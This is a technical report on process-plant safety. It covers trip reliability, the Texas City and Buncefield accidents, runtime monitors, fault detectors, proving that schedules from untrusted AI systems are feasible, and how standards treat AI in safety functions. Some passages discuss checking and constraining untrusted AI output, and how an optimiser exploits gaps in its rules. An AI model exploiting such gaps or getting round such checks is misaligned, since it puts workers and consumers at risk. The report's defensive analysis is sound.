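The reactor's trip may fail only once in 500 demands, which is stricter than SIL 2 alone requires. With yearly testing, this one device would fail about once in 114 demands. If the cooling fails once every ten years, that means a runaway about every 1,140 years, compared with the company's target of 5,000. With the three-year gap between tests, it means one every 380 years. To meet the target, technicians would have to test the device every 2,000 hours, or about every 12 weeks, and that leaves no allowance for failures of the trip's other parts.

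A logical proof of the trip program doesn't establish this number, because the proof is the same whether the valve fails once in 114 demands or once in 38. The company's own experience doesn't help much either, because failures are rare. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that yearly tests would find a failure in one such device about once every 56 years. A site with 25 of them might find one every two years.

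Adding sensors helps less when a single cause can disable them all. Lundteigen and Rausand consider three sensors, each with a failure rate of 1 in a million per hour, that shut down the plant when any two agree. With yearly tests and independent failures, the three sensors would be 57 times more reliable than one. If 10 per cent of failures disable all three at once, they are only about nine times more reliable. A technician could cause such a failure by miscalibrating three thermometers in the same way.

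Tests can also miss things. *Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime** gives a formula for this:

average probability ≈ *C*λτ/2 + (1 − *C*)λ*L*/2,

where *C* is the share of hidden failures that the test can find and *L* is the device's lifetime. If the yearly test finds 90 per cent of failures and the device stays in use for 15 years, the average is 0.021 instead of 0.0088. Testing every day would reduce it only to 0.013, because the faults the test can't find go on accumulating.

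### Texas City: a level reading that fell as the tower filled

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) explains how operators overfilled a 52-metre distillation tower while restarting it after maintenance. For more than three hours, they pumped in flammable liquid while almost none flowed out.

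The tower's level transmitter covered only a short span near the bottom. During the last two hours, its reading and the level that investigators later calculated were:

| Time | Transmitter | Calculated level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 am | 2.64 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 am | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 pm | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 pm | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The transmitter worked by buoyancy, so its reading depended on the density of the liquid. Once the liquid covered it completely, more liquid could not raise the reading. As the furnace heated the liquid, its density fell, and so did the reading. Technicians had set the transmitter for a much denser liquid, and nobody had updated its data sheet since 1975, when the tower belonged to a different process. The transmitter still functioned when investigators tested it, but the assumed conversion from buoyancy to level had failed.

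Other safeguards had also failed. A separate high-level alarm did not sound, probably because its worn parts were binding. The sight glass, which operators could have used to check the level, had been too dirty to read for years. The alarm on the drum that received the overflow had a float with a hole in it. Technicians tested that alarm every six months, but usually by pushing the float up with a rod, which could not reveal the hole. In Yokogawa's formula, the hole belongs to the share of faults that testing never finds.

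Comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out could have exposed the false level reading. At 10:10 am the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was also wrong, since probably nothing was leaving. But the two figures still implied that the tower was gaining more than 100 cubic metres an hour, while the level reading was falling. CSB found that the control screen did not show this imbalance adequately.

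Ordinary automation might also have helped. The startup procedure called for an automatic controller to hold the level at 50 per cent of the transmitter's range, but the operator kept the outlet valve closed by hand. The false reading was still 78 per cent shortly before the tower overflowed, so a controller set to 50 per cent would probably have opened the valve. A controller can sometimes work despite a faulty sensor, but it isn't safe to assume that the error will be in a harmless direction.

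### Buncefield: two safeguards and no working one

Nine months later, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the resulting explosion injured more than 40 people. *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority (the two British regulators responsible for major hazard sites), traces the overflow to a stuck gauge and a disabled switch.

The tank's level gauge stuck at 3:05 am on 11 December 2005 while petrol was still flowing in. All three high-level alarms relied on that gauge, so none sounded. The tank overflowed two and a half hours later, and over 250,000 litres escaped before the explosion. An analyst who treated the alarms as independent, each failing one time in ten, would have put the chance of all three failing together at 1 in 1,000, even though one stuck gauge could disable them all.

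A separate switch should have stopped the flow. It had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position after testing. The contractors who installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and didn't fit it. Periodic testing therefore left the switch inoperable instead of "as good as new", the condition in the reliability formula.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it and letting it settle, and did not always log the fault. They had also kept tanks in use without a working switch, in one case for at least nine months. The Competent Authority points out that because each safeguard was unreliable, the site depended more on the other.

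Here too, comparing flow with level could have caught the fault. The Competent Authority reports that later versions of the gauge software could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data. JRC, the European Commission's research service, describes a related function that was already installed. An operator could enter a tank's intended movement, and the software could warn if the level did not match it. But apparently nobody set it up correctly for this tank that night.

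### Monitoring the assumptions

A runtime monitor makes such comparisons automatically. In *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), the monitor checks at each step whether the model allows the plant's measured behaviour. The safety theorem applies to the real plant only while this check passes, and a fallback controller takes over if it fails. For the reactor's safety filter, the monitor would check that the temperature stayed within 2 K of the predicted value.

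The monitor detects a violation only after it has happened, and a plant can't undo a step as a computer program sometimes can. The model therefore needs enough margin for the fallback to succeed after one bad step. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise calls for timing margins or bounds on what can change between observations. It also recommends that a monitor classify each assumption as established, violated or unknown, and that a missing or outdated reading count as unknown. Under this rule, the unchanging level reading during a delivery at Buncefield would not have counted as evidence that the tank was safe.

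*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sets out what engineers should specify for each monitored assumption, including the signal, the threshold, the response and who resolves the problem. For the reactor, part of that list might be:

| Assumption | Evidence | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket removes at least 9 kW per kelvin | Coolant flow and temperatures | Estimate below 9.3, allowing for error | Stop the feed; clean the jacket or repeat the proof |
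| Reagent reacts about as fast as it arrives | Heat removed compared with heat expected | Shortfall above 5 per cent | Stop the feed and keep stirring |
| Thermometer is accurate to 1 K | A second thermometer of a different type | Difference above 2 K | Treat the temperature as unknown and stop the feed |
| Feed valve closes within 2 seconds | Position switch, at the end of every batch | Slower than 2 seconds | Start no new batch until repaired |

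*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that engineers can't monitor every verified property directly. They can't directly measure the amount of unreacted reagent, for example, so the second row relies on a heat balance. If the heat released fell 5 per cent short throughout the feed, just too little to cross the threshold, 5 per cent of the charge would build up undetected. That could add 10 K to the temperature after a cooling failure, half of the reactor's safety margin.

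The fallback needs particular care. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that one sensing or model failure can invalidate both the decision to allow an action and the fallback. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* concludes that the fallback's guarantee can't simply rely on the assumption whose failure triggered the fallback.

The reactor's backup could break this rule. With a clean jacket and a quarter of the charge unreacted, the backup can keep the batch below 90 °C if it takes over at 88 °C. If heat transfer were 20 per cent lower, the batch would reach about 96 °C. The proof that the batch stays below 160 °C would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the jacket removing any heat. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same idea in an example about self-driving cars, where the backup system has a smaller safety specification and a world model with weaker assumptions.

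### What fault detectors find

Engineers can write a check for each fault they have thought of. A statistical fault detector is more general because it learns what normal data looks like and raises an alarm when new data differs too much.

*Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector on the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant that DEPLOY-RL also used. The researchers trained a neural network to reconstruct fault-free sensor data and treated a large reconstruction error as a sign of a fault. Their main score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen stretch of faulty data as more abnormal than a randomly chosen stretch of normal data. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

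| Fault | Score |
|---|---|
| Reactor's cooling-water valve sticks | 0.918 |
| Reaction rates drift slowly | 0.918 |
| Condenser's cooling-water valve sticks | 0.519 |
| Reactor's cooling water changes temperature suddenly and stays there | 0.515 |

The average over 20 faults was 0.772. Two valves with the same kind of fault gave completely different results, so a vendor's claim to detect "sticking valves" would mean little unless it specified which valves. The method subtracts each stretch's own average from the data, so a lasting shift largely disappears once the plant has settled, which may explain the last row.

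Other methods do better on some of these faults. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports better detection than competing methods on difficult faults, including the condenser valve fault. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) found that one new method detected the larger version of fault 3 better than two others did. Researchers commonly call faults 3 and 9, which affect the temperature of a feed stream, undetectable. An undetectable fault may just be one that existing methods miss, but a plant that uses those methods would still miss it.

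Slow wear is hard to detect, Ammar Khodja and colleagues explain, because most detectors combine all of a plant's normal operating conditions into one broad definition of normal. Catalyst ageing or sensor drift then has to become severe before it looks abnormal, while a legitimate change of conditions can set off a false alarm. They propose a separate definition for each operating condition but have not yet tested it. A batch reactor would need something like this because its conditions change throughout every batch.

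An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. The researchers compared the 50 sensor pairs that their network linked most strongly with 22 pairs that have a known physical connection. Only two pairs appeared in both sets, whereas simple correlation found seven of the known pairs. An operator who used the network's links to trace a fault could easily inspect the wrong part of the plant.

### Wider bounds and adapting models

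Engineers can allow for wear in advance. If they prove the reactor safe for any heat transfer down to 8 kW per kelvin, a 20 per cent loss no longer invalidates the guarantee. But they can then count on the jacket to remove only 320 kW at 80 °C, so the feed has to take at least 4 hours 23 minutes instead of 4 hours. Keeping the original 12.5 per cent reserve would lengthen the feed to 5 hours. The company would lose the extra time on every batch, even with a clean jacket.

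Measuring the jacket's heat transfer and slowing the feed only when necessary is cheaper. A model that adapts to plant data can do this and can also help the company schedule cleaning. If the estimate falls from 10 kW per kelvin by 0.1 a week, the jacket will reach the 8.75 limit in about 12 weeks, so the company can arrange to clean it before then.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a learned world model could keep training while the system runs. As with a digital twin, these automatic updates can hide a hazard, and worn sensors add to the risk. If the data came from a drifting thermometer, the model would learn to predict the false readings, so the company would also have to check the thermometer against an independent instrument.

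### The cost of stopping

Switching to a safe state is the most dependable response when an assumption fails, but a sensitive monitor will sometimes stop a healthy plant. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) describes the simplest kind of detector, which flags any sensor more than three standard deviations from its average. If readings follow a normal distribution, 0.27 per cent will exceed that limit by chance. The Tennessee Eastman process has 52 variables sampled every three minutes, so this rule would raise about 67 false alarms a day.

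Even a better detector can give mostly false alarms when real faults are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reactor's batches has a dangerous fault, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of those faults but also stops 2 per cent of healthy batches. Only about one stop in 23 would be justified. At one batch a day, the company would interrupt about seven healthy batches a year, and its operators would soon expect every alarm to be false. At Texas City, one high-level alarm came on at 3:09 am and stayed on until the accident ten hours later. Operators often filled the tower past that level during startups.

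Requiring sensors to agree before they stop the plant can reduce false trips, but it also reduces protection. If either of two sensors can stop the plant, one faulty sensor is enough to halt production. Requiring two out of three to agree prevents this. On Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas, however, the three-sensor arrangement is three times as likely as the two-sensor one to miss a real need for shutdown, excluding failures that affect every sensor at once.

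Stopping the plant, even on a false trip, can create hazards as well as lose production, because operators have to start it again. CSB calls startup an especially hazardous period, and most startups of the Texas City tower had involved high liquid levels. If the invented reactor trips halfway through a feed, the operators have to deal with a partly reacted batch. The batch may cool, and reagent may accumulate in it if they resume the feed too soon.

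Commercial pressure also discourages people from stopping a process. Buncefield's staff gave priority to two pipelines because they believed the site might face a financial penalty for slowing them. After the explosion, courts ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The losses at Texas City exceeded $1.5 billion. Companies can see the cost of a false trip immediately, but they have no record of avoided explosions to weigh against it.

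### Faults that monitors miss and faults that people ignore

Some faults produce no signal until it is too late. A safety valve that stays open for months provides no evidence that it can still close. A batch plant has an advantage because its feed valve closes at the end of every batch, and a position switch can time each closure. Monitors also miss hazards that leave no trace in normal readings, such as the second reaction at T2 Laboratories.

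At Texas City and Buncefield, however, people already knew about several of the failures. Operators at Texas City had reported the transmitter, the sight glass and a vent valve before the startup. Supervisors postponed the transmitter repair because the schedule left too little time for it, and one of them signed off instrument checks that technicians had not finished. Another monitor would have produced one more report of faults that people already knew about. In an article on Texas City, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) suggests measuring how long equipment stays in a failed state, as a percentage of the time the plant runs, which would have made the neglect visible.

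The reactor's PLC could also keep the feed closed until a failed safeguard has passed its test. A manager in a hurry might still bypass that rule, or the trip itself. The trip is allowed to fail at most once in 500 demands, so it can be out of action for at most 0.2 per cent of the time. Bypassing it for 17.5 hours a year would use up that allowance, even if the equipment never failed.

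## Can a production schedule be proved feasible, and what safety does that buy?

A short program can prove that a production schedule is feasible, even if the schedule came from an untrusted AI system. The proof usually does more to save money than to prevent accidents, because interlocks still guard the equipment. It matters more for safety when a schedule can create a hazard that no interlock detects, such as traces of an allergen in a mixing vessel or a repeatedly postponed valve test.

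### What a schedule has to satisfy

A schedule gives every operation a machine and a start time. In the job shop, the standard textbook problem, each job is a fixed sequence of operations. Every operation needs a particular machine for a known time, and a machine handles one operation at a time. The usual aim is to minimise the makespan, the time from the first start to the last finish. Batch scheduling adds other constraints. For example, several vessels may share a cooling supply, a vessel may need cleaning between products, and a half-finished product may spoil if it waits too long for the next step.

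Checking a schedule against such rules is simple arithmetic. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) studied a problem in which 100 jobs each visit 1,000 machines. A checker needs 99,900 comparisons to confirm that every operation waits for the one before it in its job. After sorting each machine's operations by start time, it needs another 99,000 to confirm that none overlap. A computer can do all this in a fraction of a second.

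Finding a good schedule is far harder than checking one. With only ten jobs and ten machines, each machine could take the jobs in 3.6 million different orders, which gives about 4 × 10⁶⁵ combinations for the whole shop. Job-shop scheduling is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to be fast on every large problem. This makes scheduling a natural task for an untrusted AI system, which can search for schedules while a small checker rejects any that break a rule.

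### Three reactors and one cooling supply

Suppose three copies of the invented reactor run a recipe with half the usual charge, so that each feed takes two hours instead of four. The reactors share 900 kW of cooling. If the reagent reacts as fast as it arrives, each reactor needs 350 kW of cooling during its feed. Three feeds at once would need 1,050 kW, so at most two may run at the same time.

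An AI system proposes feeding reactors A and B from 0:00 to 2:00 and reactor C from 2:00 to 4:00. Total demand can rise only when a feed starts, so the checker adds up the demand at each start. It finds 700 kW at 0:00 and 350 kW at 2:00, and approves the schedule.

Feeding takes four hours, twice as long as it would with unlimited cooling. No schedule that works in whole minutes can be faster. If all three feeds finished by 3:59, each would have to start by 1:59, and none could end before 2:00. All three would then be feeding between 1:59 and 2:00, which would need 1,050 kW of cooling, more than is available.

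That conclusion depends on the assumption that a reactor feeds at the full rate or not at all. If operators could slow the feeds, all three reactors could run together at 300 kW each and finish in 2 hours 20 minutes. A checker can't find this option because the model doesn't include it.

### Proving that no better schedule exists

In constraint programming, an engineer lists the unknowns, such as start times, and the rules they must satisfy. A solver rules out values that can't be part of any solution, tries one of the remaining values, and repeats. Anyone can check a schedule the solver finds by comparing it with the rules, but the user has nothing to check if the solver reports that no schedule exists or that no better one exists.

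Solvers make mistakes of this kind. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) tested solvers on other optimisation problems and reported nine runs in which Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, wrongly declared a result optimal. The researchers caught the errors through proof logging, in which a solver records its reasoning for a separate program to check. Logging added about 11 per cent to the typical solving time, but checking the log typically took almost six times as long as solving.

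*Formally Verified Certification of Constraint Programming Proofs* (Flippo, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with its own proof format designed for constraint programming, checking is usually faster than solving. The group's earlier system, in *A Multi-Stage Proof Logging Framework to Certify the Correctness of CP Solvers* (Flippo, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024), translated each proof into another format. The new checker reads the original problem and has built-in rules for several common constraints, including shared capacity. A proof assistant has verified the checker, so users mainly have to trust the roughly 200 lines that define what a scheduling problem means.

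In this format, the argument about the three reactors would look roughly like this, with times in minutes:

1. If feeding ends by 239, reactor A starts by 119. The same is true of B and C.
2. No reactor starts before 0.
3. If all three start between 0 and 119, they exceed the cooling limit.
4. Feeding therefore can't end by 239.

A proof that no schedule exists is probably more useful for safety than one that a schedule is optimal. Suppose a manager wants three batches and a valve test finished in one shift, and the solver finds no schedule. Someone may suspect the solver gave up too early and drop the valve test to get an answer. A checked proof shows that the company has to change the deadline, the equipment or the rules.

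AI agents can also rewrite an optimisation model so that it solves faster, but this can introduce errors. *RPX* (2026) checks certificates for such rewrites. The guarantee covers only the relation between the two models, so if the original omitted the cooling limit, a faithful rewrite would omit it too.

### The lacquer factory

Another way to find a schedule is to treat it as a path through a timed automaton, a set of states and transitions with clocks that measure elapsed time. Behrmann, Brinksma and colleagues applied this method to an industrial partner's lacquer production in *Scheduling Lacquer Production by Reachability Analysis* (2005), as part of the European project AMETIST.

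In their model, each production step occupies a resource, such as a mixing vessel, for the processing time and then releases it. Every order has its own automaton, and these automata run in parallel. The researchers used the model checker Uppaal to check whether the factory could reach a state in which every order was finished before its due date. If it can, Uppaal returns a schedule in the form of the steps that lead to that state.

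The basic case had 29 orders over two months. Uppaal's unrestricted search found no schedule within ten minutes. When the researchers forbade an order to leave a free machine idle and then take it later, Uppaal found a schedule in half a second. With a limit of four active orders and two other restrictions, it scheduled 219 orders in 3.5 seconds. Some of these restrictions could exclude good schedules, but they couldn't make an infeasible one look feasible.

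A fuller version included working hours, storage costs, late deliveries, and 5 to 20 hours of cleaning when a filling line changed product. Some of the schedules cost half as much as the partner's own, though the researchers couldn't tell whether cheaper ones existed.

The hardest part of the modelling was getting information from the partner. Behrmann and colleagues had to write a dictionary of the factory's terms. They also found that the partner's planning software had shaped its description of the problem, and they wondered whether they had modelled the factory or only the partner's model of it. For example, the partner had set very high penalties for late delivery because that was how it made the software meet deadlines.

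### How well AI schedules

Language models are unreliable at writing schedules directly. In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) tested 13 models, without tools, on 1,132 scheduling problems written in ordinary English. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced a feasible schedule for 55.9 per cent of the problems, and the average was 15.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 solved at least 96 per cent of the job-shop problems at every level of difficulty, but only 4 per cent of the hardest projects with shared-capacity limits, the type of rule that governs the reactors' cooling.

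GPT-5.5's success rate on 470 of the problems also fell, from 84.0 to 61.5 per cent, when the researchers varied the order of the rules, the names and the phrasing without changing the problem itself. In the plain version, its typical feasible schedule was 4.3 per cent worse than the best known, but a few were so bad that the average was 747 per cent worse. On a different benchmark, *ConstraintBench* (2026), the typical gap for feasible job-shop schedules was 1.3 per cent.

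A solver helps most models. In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026), language models wrote programs for a constraint solver instead of writing schedules. On 300 problems, the results for three of the models were:

| Model | Feasible when writing schedules | Feasible when writing solver code |
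|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% |

With the solver, the typical feasible schedule from each of these models matched the best known schedule. Almost half of the attempts still failed, because the solver relies on the model to describe the problem correctly. The researchers then designed a small language in which a model only has to name tasks, resources and rules. It raised the success rate of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, from 21.7 per cent with ordinary solver code to 55.3 per cent.

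A common error is confusing a machine that serves one job at a time with a resource that several jobs can share. If an AI system made this mistake with the reactors' cooling, it would feed the reactors one after another and take six hours, which is slow but safe. If it left out the cooling limit, it would feed all three at once and finish in two hours. A checker built from the AI's own model would approve both schedules, so an engineer should write the checker's rules, as with PLC programs.

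Factory problems have more complicated rules than most benchmarks. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) tested AI systems on writing constraint programs for six industrial problems, including a bottling line that requires cleaning between products and allows no delay between filling and capping. A language model asked directly produced a correct program 14.8 per cent of the time. A pair of agents did so 59.3 per cent of the time, with one formulating the problem and the other writing the code with access to the solver's manual.

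Of 104 incorrect programs, 89 failed obviously, either stopping with an error message or giving unusable output. However, the researchers counted a program as correct if it ran without errors and its result matched the reference value. A program that omitted a rule could therefore pass if the rule made no difference to the best result in the test data. An omitted cleaning rule, for example, might cause trouble only months later, when one particular product was made right after another.

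The strongest results come from AI agents that write their own solvers. In Albrecht and colleagues' job shop of 100,000 operations, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 worked for 102 minutes, at a cost of about $10, and found a schedule of 527,000 time units, compared with 533,080 for the previous best known schedule. The agent fixed a target length, allowed operations to overlap on the machines, then gradually removed the overlaps. Most of the schedules it considered were therefore infeasible, so the result needs a final feasibility check.

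The researchers reran the agent's solver, unchanged, on ten problems of the same size. With 16 processor cores and 30 minutes per run, its best schedules were at most 1.6 per cent longer than the theoretical minimum. Those from two commercial solvers, CP Optimizer and Hexaly, exceeded the minimum by 2.4 to 5.3 per cent. On two problems the agent's solver reached the minimum, which is the total processing time of the longest job. No schedule can be shorter than that, so these two schedules needed no elaborate proof of optimality.

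Albrecht and colleagues verified every schedule with checkers that shared no code with the solvers, and tested the checkers on deliberately corrupted schedules. The same approach exposed errors in earlier research. Two published schedules assigned an operation to a machine that could not perform it, and 11 published results were better than any valid schedule for the public data could achieve. The agents' success may not carry over to factories, where problems are less regular. On a set of problems with transport robots, an approach based on CP Optimizer did better than the agent's solver in 20 of 21 cases.

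### When a bad schedule is dangerous

Most scheduling errors are expensive rather than dangerous. If a schedule sends a second batch to a full tank, a level interlock should block the transfer, and the company loses some time. If three reactors overload the cooling, each reactor's own trip should close its feed at 90 °C. A feasibility proof makes such events less frequent, but other safeguards already cover them. The exceptions are hazards that the safeguards may miss:

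| Hazard | Why an interlock may miss it | Rule for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Shared utilities | Each trip responds to only one reactor | Total demand stays within the present supply |
| Incompatible materials | Level and temperature sensors can't identify a residue | Certain products never share a line without a flush between them |
| Holding time | A slow decomposition can begin below every trip setting | The next step starts within a stated time |
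| Allergens and drug residues | Plants rarely have a sensor that detects traces | A full clean comes before any product that must be free of them |
| Postponed maintenance | A failed safeguard can look healthy | Every test has a latest permitted date |

Staggering the reactors limits how many need emergency cooling, pressure relief and an operator's attention at the same moment. It doesn't reduce the total time at risk. Three two-hour feeds add up to six reactor-hours whether or not they overlap, so a random cooling failure is just as likely to catch any given reactor in the middle of its feed. The checker needs an up-to-date figure for the cooling supply. If the chiller lost a quarter of its capacity, it could provide only 675 kW, too little for even two reactors.

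A limit on holding time might have prevented the Seveso accident, in which workers left an unfinished batch over a weekend. A schedule could have stopped them from starting any batch they couldn't finish before the plant closed.

Cleaning rules are easy to get wrong, and an optimiser will exploit any gap in them. Suppose a line needs a three-hour clean between nut chocolate and nut-free biscuits. Plain chocolate labelled "may contain nuts" can follow nut chocolate without cleaning, and biscuits can follow plain chocolate after a quick rinse. If the model tracks only the previous product, the optimiser can save almost three hours by scheduling plain chocolate between the other two, and nut residue may reach the biscuits. The lacquer model tracked only the last type of product on each filling line, which may be good enough for colours. For allergens, the model must treat nuts as present until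 the line has had a full clean.

The company should also write safety rules as absolute limits, because an optimiser can trade penalties for breaking a rule against profit, as MPC does with soft limits. If the penalty for postponing a valve test is smaller than the penalty for delaying an order, technicians at a busy plant might never do the test. For the reactor's shut-off valve, the checker should reject any schedule that leaves more than 2,000 hours between tests.

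### When a feed runs late

A feasible schedule can still fail if an operation takes longer than planned. Suppose the reactor feeds take from 2 hours to 2 hours 20 minutes, and reactor C starts at 2:00 whether or not A and B have finished. If A and B are both 20 minutes late, all three feed together and cooling demand reaches 1,050 kW. In this plant the consequences would be small. If the reactors shared the shortage equally, each would be 50 kW short and would warm by about 2 K in those 20 minutes. The margin would be much smaller for a product that spoils or decomposes after a short delay.

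Robust scheduling means finding a schedule that stays feasible for all, or nearly all, durations in a stated range. The simplest method is to leave a gap. If C starts at 2:20, at most two reactors feed at once, and feeding ends between 4:20 and 4:40. With fixed start times, a checker has to test both the longest durations, which are the worst case for the cooling, and the shortest, which can be the worst case for a holding limit because a batch that finishes early waits longer for its next step.

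Lengthening every step to allow for breakdowns works less well than leaving a well-placed gap. The lacquer company lengthened its steps, counting a 10-hour step on a machine that works 85 per cent of the time as 11.8 hours. *Synthesis and stochastic assessment of schedules for lacquer production* examined how faults affected the schedules. According to Behrmann and colleagues, the longer times made the factory less likely to meet its due dates. The extra time is wasted if the machine keeps running, and too little may be left when it does fail.

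For the reactors, a rule works better than a fixed start time. If C starts as soon as either A or B finishes, feeding can end at 4:00 when nothing is late and still ends by 4:40 in the worst case. The cooling limit holds however long the feeds take. A PLC can enforce the same rule as an interlock, independent of the schedule, by keeping a third feed valve closed while two are open. A model checker can verify the few lines of code this takes.

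But waiting can also be hazardous. Suppose the contents of C can stay hot for only 30 minutes before the feed starts, and a fault delays both A and B by 40 minutes. Starting C would break the cooling limit, and waiting would break the holding limit. A robust plan would heat C only after A or B has finished, or make sure the operators can always cool C down again.

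## Would standards and regulators accept AI control backed by proofs?

Standards and regulators would probably accept a learned controller in a plant's normal control system, with or without a proof, as long as separate safeguards remain in place. Getting approval for AI inside a safety function is much harder. A proof would answer only some of an assessor's questions, because many concern hazards, hardware and people.

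### How a safety function gets approved today

Two international standards govern most of this work. IEC 61508 is the general standard, which makers of safety devices follow, and IEC 61511 is the version for process plants. Lecture slides from NTNU (2024), a Norwegian university, explain that a safety instrumented system performs one or more safety functions, each with its own SIL. For the invented reactor's 90 °C trip, approval would involve four steps:

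1. **Hazard analysis.** The HAZOP identifies loss of cooling as a hazard, and a further calculation shows that the trip needs SIL 2.
2. **Independent design.** Engineers choose a thermometer, a safety PLC and a valve that together meet SIL 2. They keep these separate from normal control, so that one fault can't disable both.
3. **Validation.** The company tests the installed trip from thermometer to valve. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that IEC 61511 recommends an independent body to validate critical software.
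4. **Management of change.** Before anyone alters the trip, the recipe or the equipment, the company works out which earlier steps the change affects and repeats them.

The last step applies even if nobody modifies the trip. Raising the feed until the reaction releases 380 kW would change the hazard analysis, so the company would have to review it.

### Where the standards recommend formal methods

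According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, IEC 61508 recommends formal methods at several stages of software development, depending on how critical the software is. IEC 61511 recommends them for specifying requirements, and its guidance suggests cause-and-effect matrices, state machines and logic diagrams. A company can therefore follow this advice without proving anything about its program.

IEC 61508's software part grades techniques for each SIL, with labels such as "not recommended", "recommended" and "highly recommended". These grades allow exceptions. Omron, an automation company, says of similar tables in another part of the standard that a company may omit a highly recommended technique if it explains why.

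An IEC supplement, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), covers proofs in the most detail. It introduces the "assurance point", which consists of two pieces of software or documentation and a provable property relating them. The reactor's cause-and-effect matrix and its trip program could form one assurance point, with the property that the program does what the matrix specifies. The program and its compiled machine code could form another, which would address the risk of a compiler error.

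According to the IEC, successful use of proof techniques increases confidence that software meets the requirements of its safety integrity level (SIL). The IEC also acknowledges that a proof can be too complex for an assessor to check reliably. A machine-checkable certificate would let the assessor concentrate on whether the right property was proved.

IEC 61508 is less favourable to AI. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chip maker's blog post, reports that the standard's software part advises against AI above SIL 1 and gives no advice for or against it at SIL 1. The reactor's trip needs SIL 2, so putting a neural network inside it would go against the standard's advice. That advice dates from 2010, and a company could presumably argue for an exception, but it would have to persuade its assessor.

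### AI outside the safety function

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps to design safety functions. It offers guidance rather than mandatory requirements, as the testing and certification company Nemko points out. A successor series, TS 22440, is in preparation. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, lists the same three uses for the new series' part on guidance. ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of another part, on examples of application, on 11 April 2026.

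It is easier to protect an AI controller with conventional safeguards, as ENEOS Materials did with its distillation column. As *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) explains, process safety assumes that every operator, controller and program can eventually be wrong, so independent protection has to work when they are. Koelemij would let AI optimise a plant but not change trip settings, modify shutdown logic or bypass a safeguard.

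Even if the safeguards stay the same, the company has to revisit the hazard analysis, because a bad controller would trigger them more often. Suppose cooling failures require the reactor's trip to act once every ten years, and dangerous controller failures add another demand every two years. Keeping runaways to one in 5,000 years would then require a SIL 3 trip, because it could fail only once in 3,000 demands instead of once in 500.

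A proof could help show that the controller fails less often. But HSE's limit for normal control systems, about one dangerous failure in eleven years, would still apply, even to a safety filter running on the control system. If the company wanted to count the filter as protection, it would need its own SIL, with suitably independent sensors and hardware.

### AI inside the safety function

A neural network might recognise a developing runaway reaction earlier than a fixed temperature limit would. But a heat balance could detect reagent accumulating in the reactor with a few lines of arithmetic, which are easier to verify and approve than a neural network.

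AI is more appealing where no simple formula exists. For example, a camera system might stop a robot when a person comes near. But nobody can write an exact formula for which images contain a person, so it is unclear what a verifier should prove. The contents list of TR 5469, published by Standards Australia, includes diversity, statistical evaluation and robust learning. These methods can make failures less likely, but they don't prove that the camera will recognise everyone.

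Using AI to write a conventional trip program looks more promising, because the assessor would judge ordinary PLC code rather than a neural network.

For any of these uses, a proof could replace only part of the evidence:

| Evidence | Could a proof replace it? |
|---|---|
| Tests of the trip logic | Largely, though some tests should remain to catch errors in the tools |
| Retests after a program edit | Largely, if the verifier checks the new version against the same property |
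| Hazard analysis and SIL target | No, because they determine what the proof has to show |
| Failure rates of sensors and valves | No, because these come from tests and experience |
| Validation of the installed trip | No, because a wire may be loose or a valve may stick |
| Measurements that support the plant model | No, because the proof takes the model as given |

### European rules for AI in machinery

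In the European Union, a learned controller may also have to satisfy the AI Act. The Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which can include AI that acts as a safety component of a regulated product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed these requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses.

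The regulation also moved the detailed requirements for AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write these requirements, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational safety body KAN, describes the change as long contentious. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Meanwhile, manufacturers can use relevant standards written for the AI Act to show that their machines comply.

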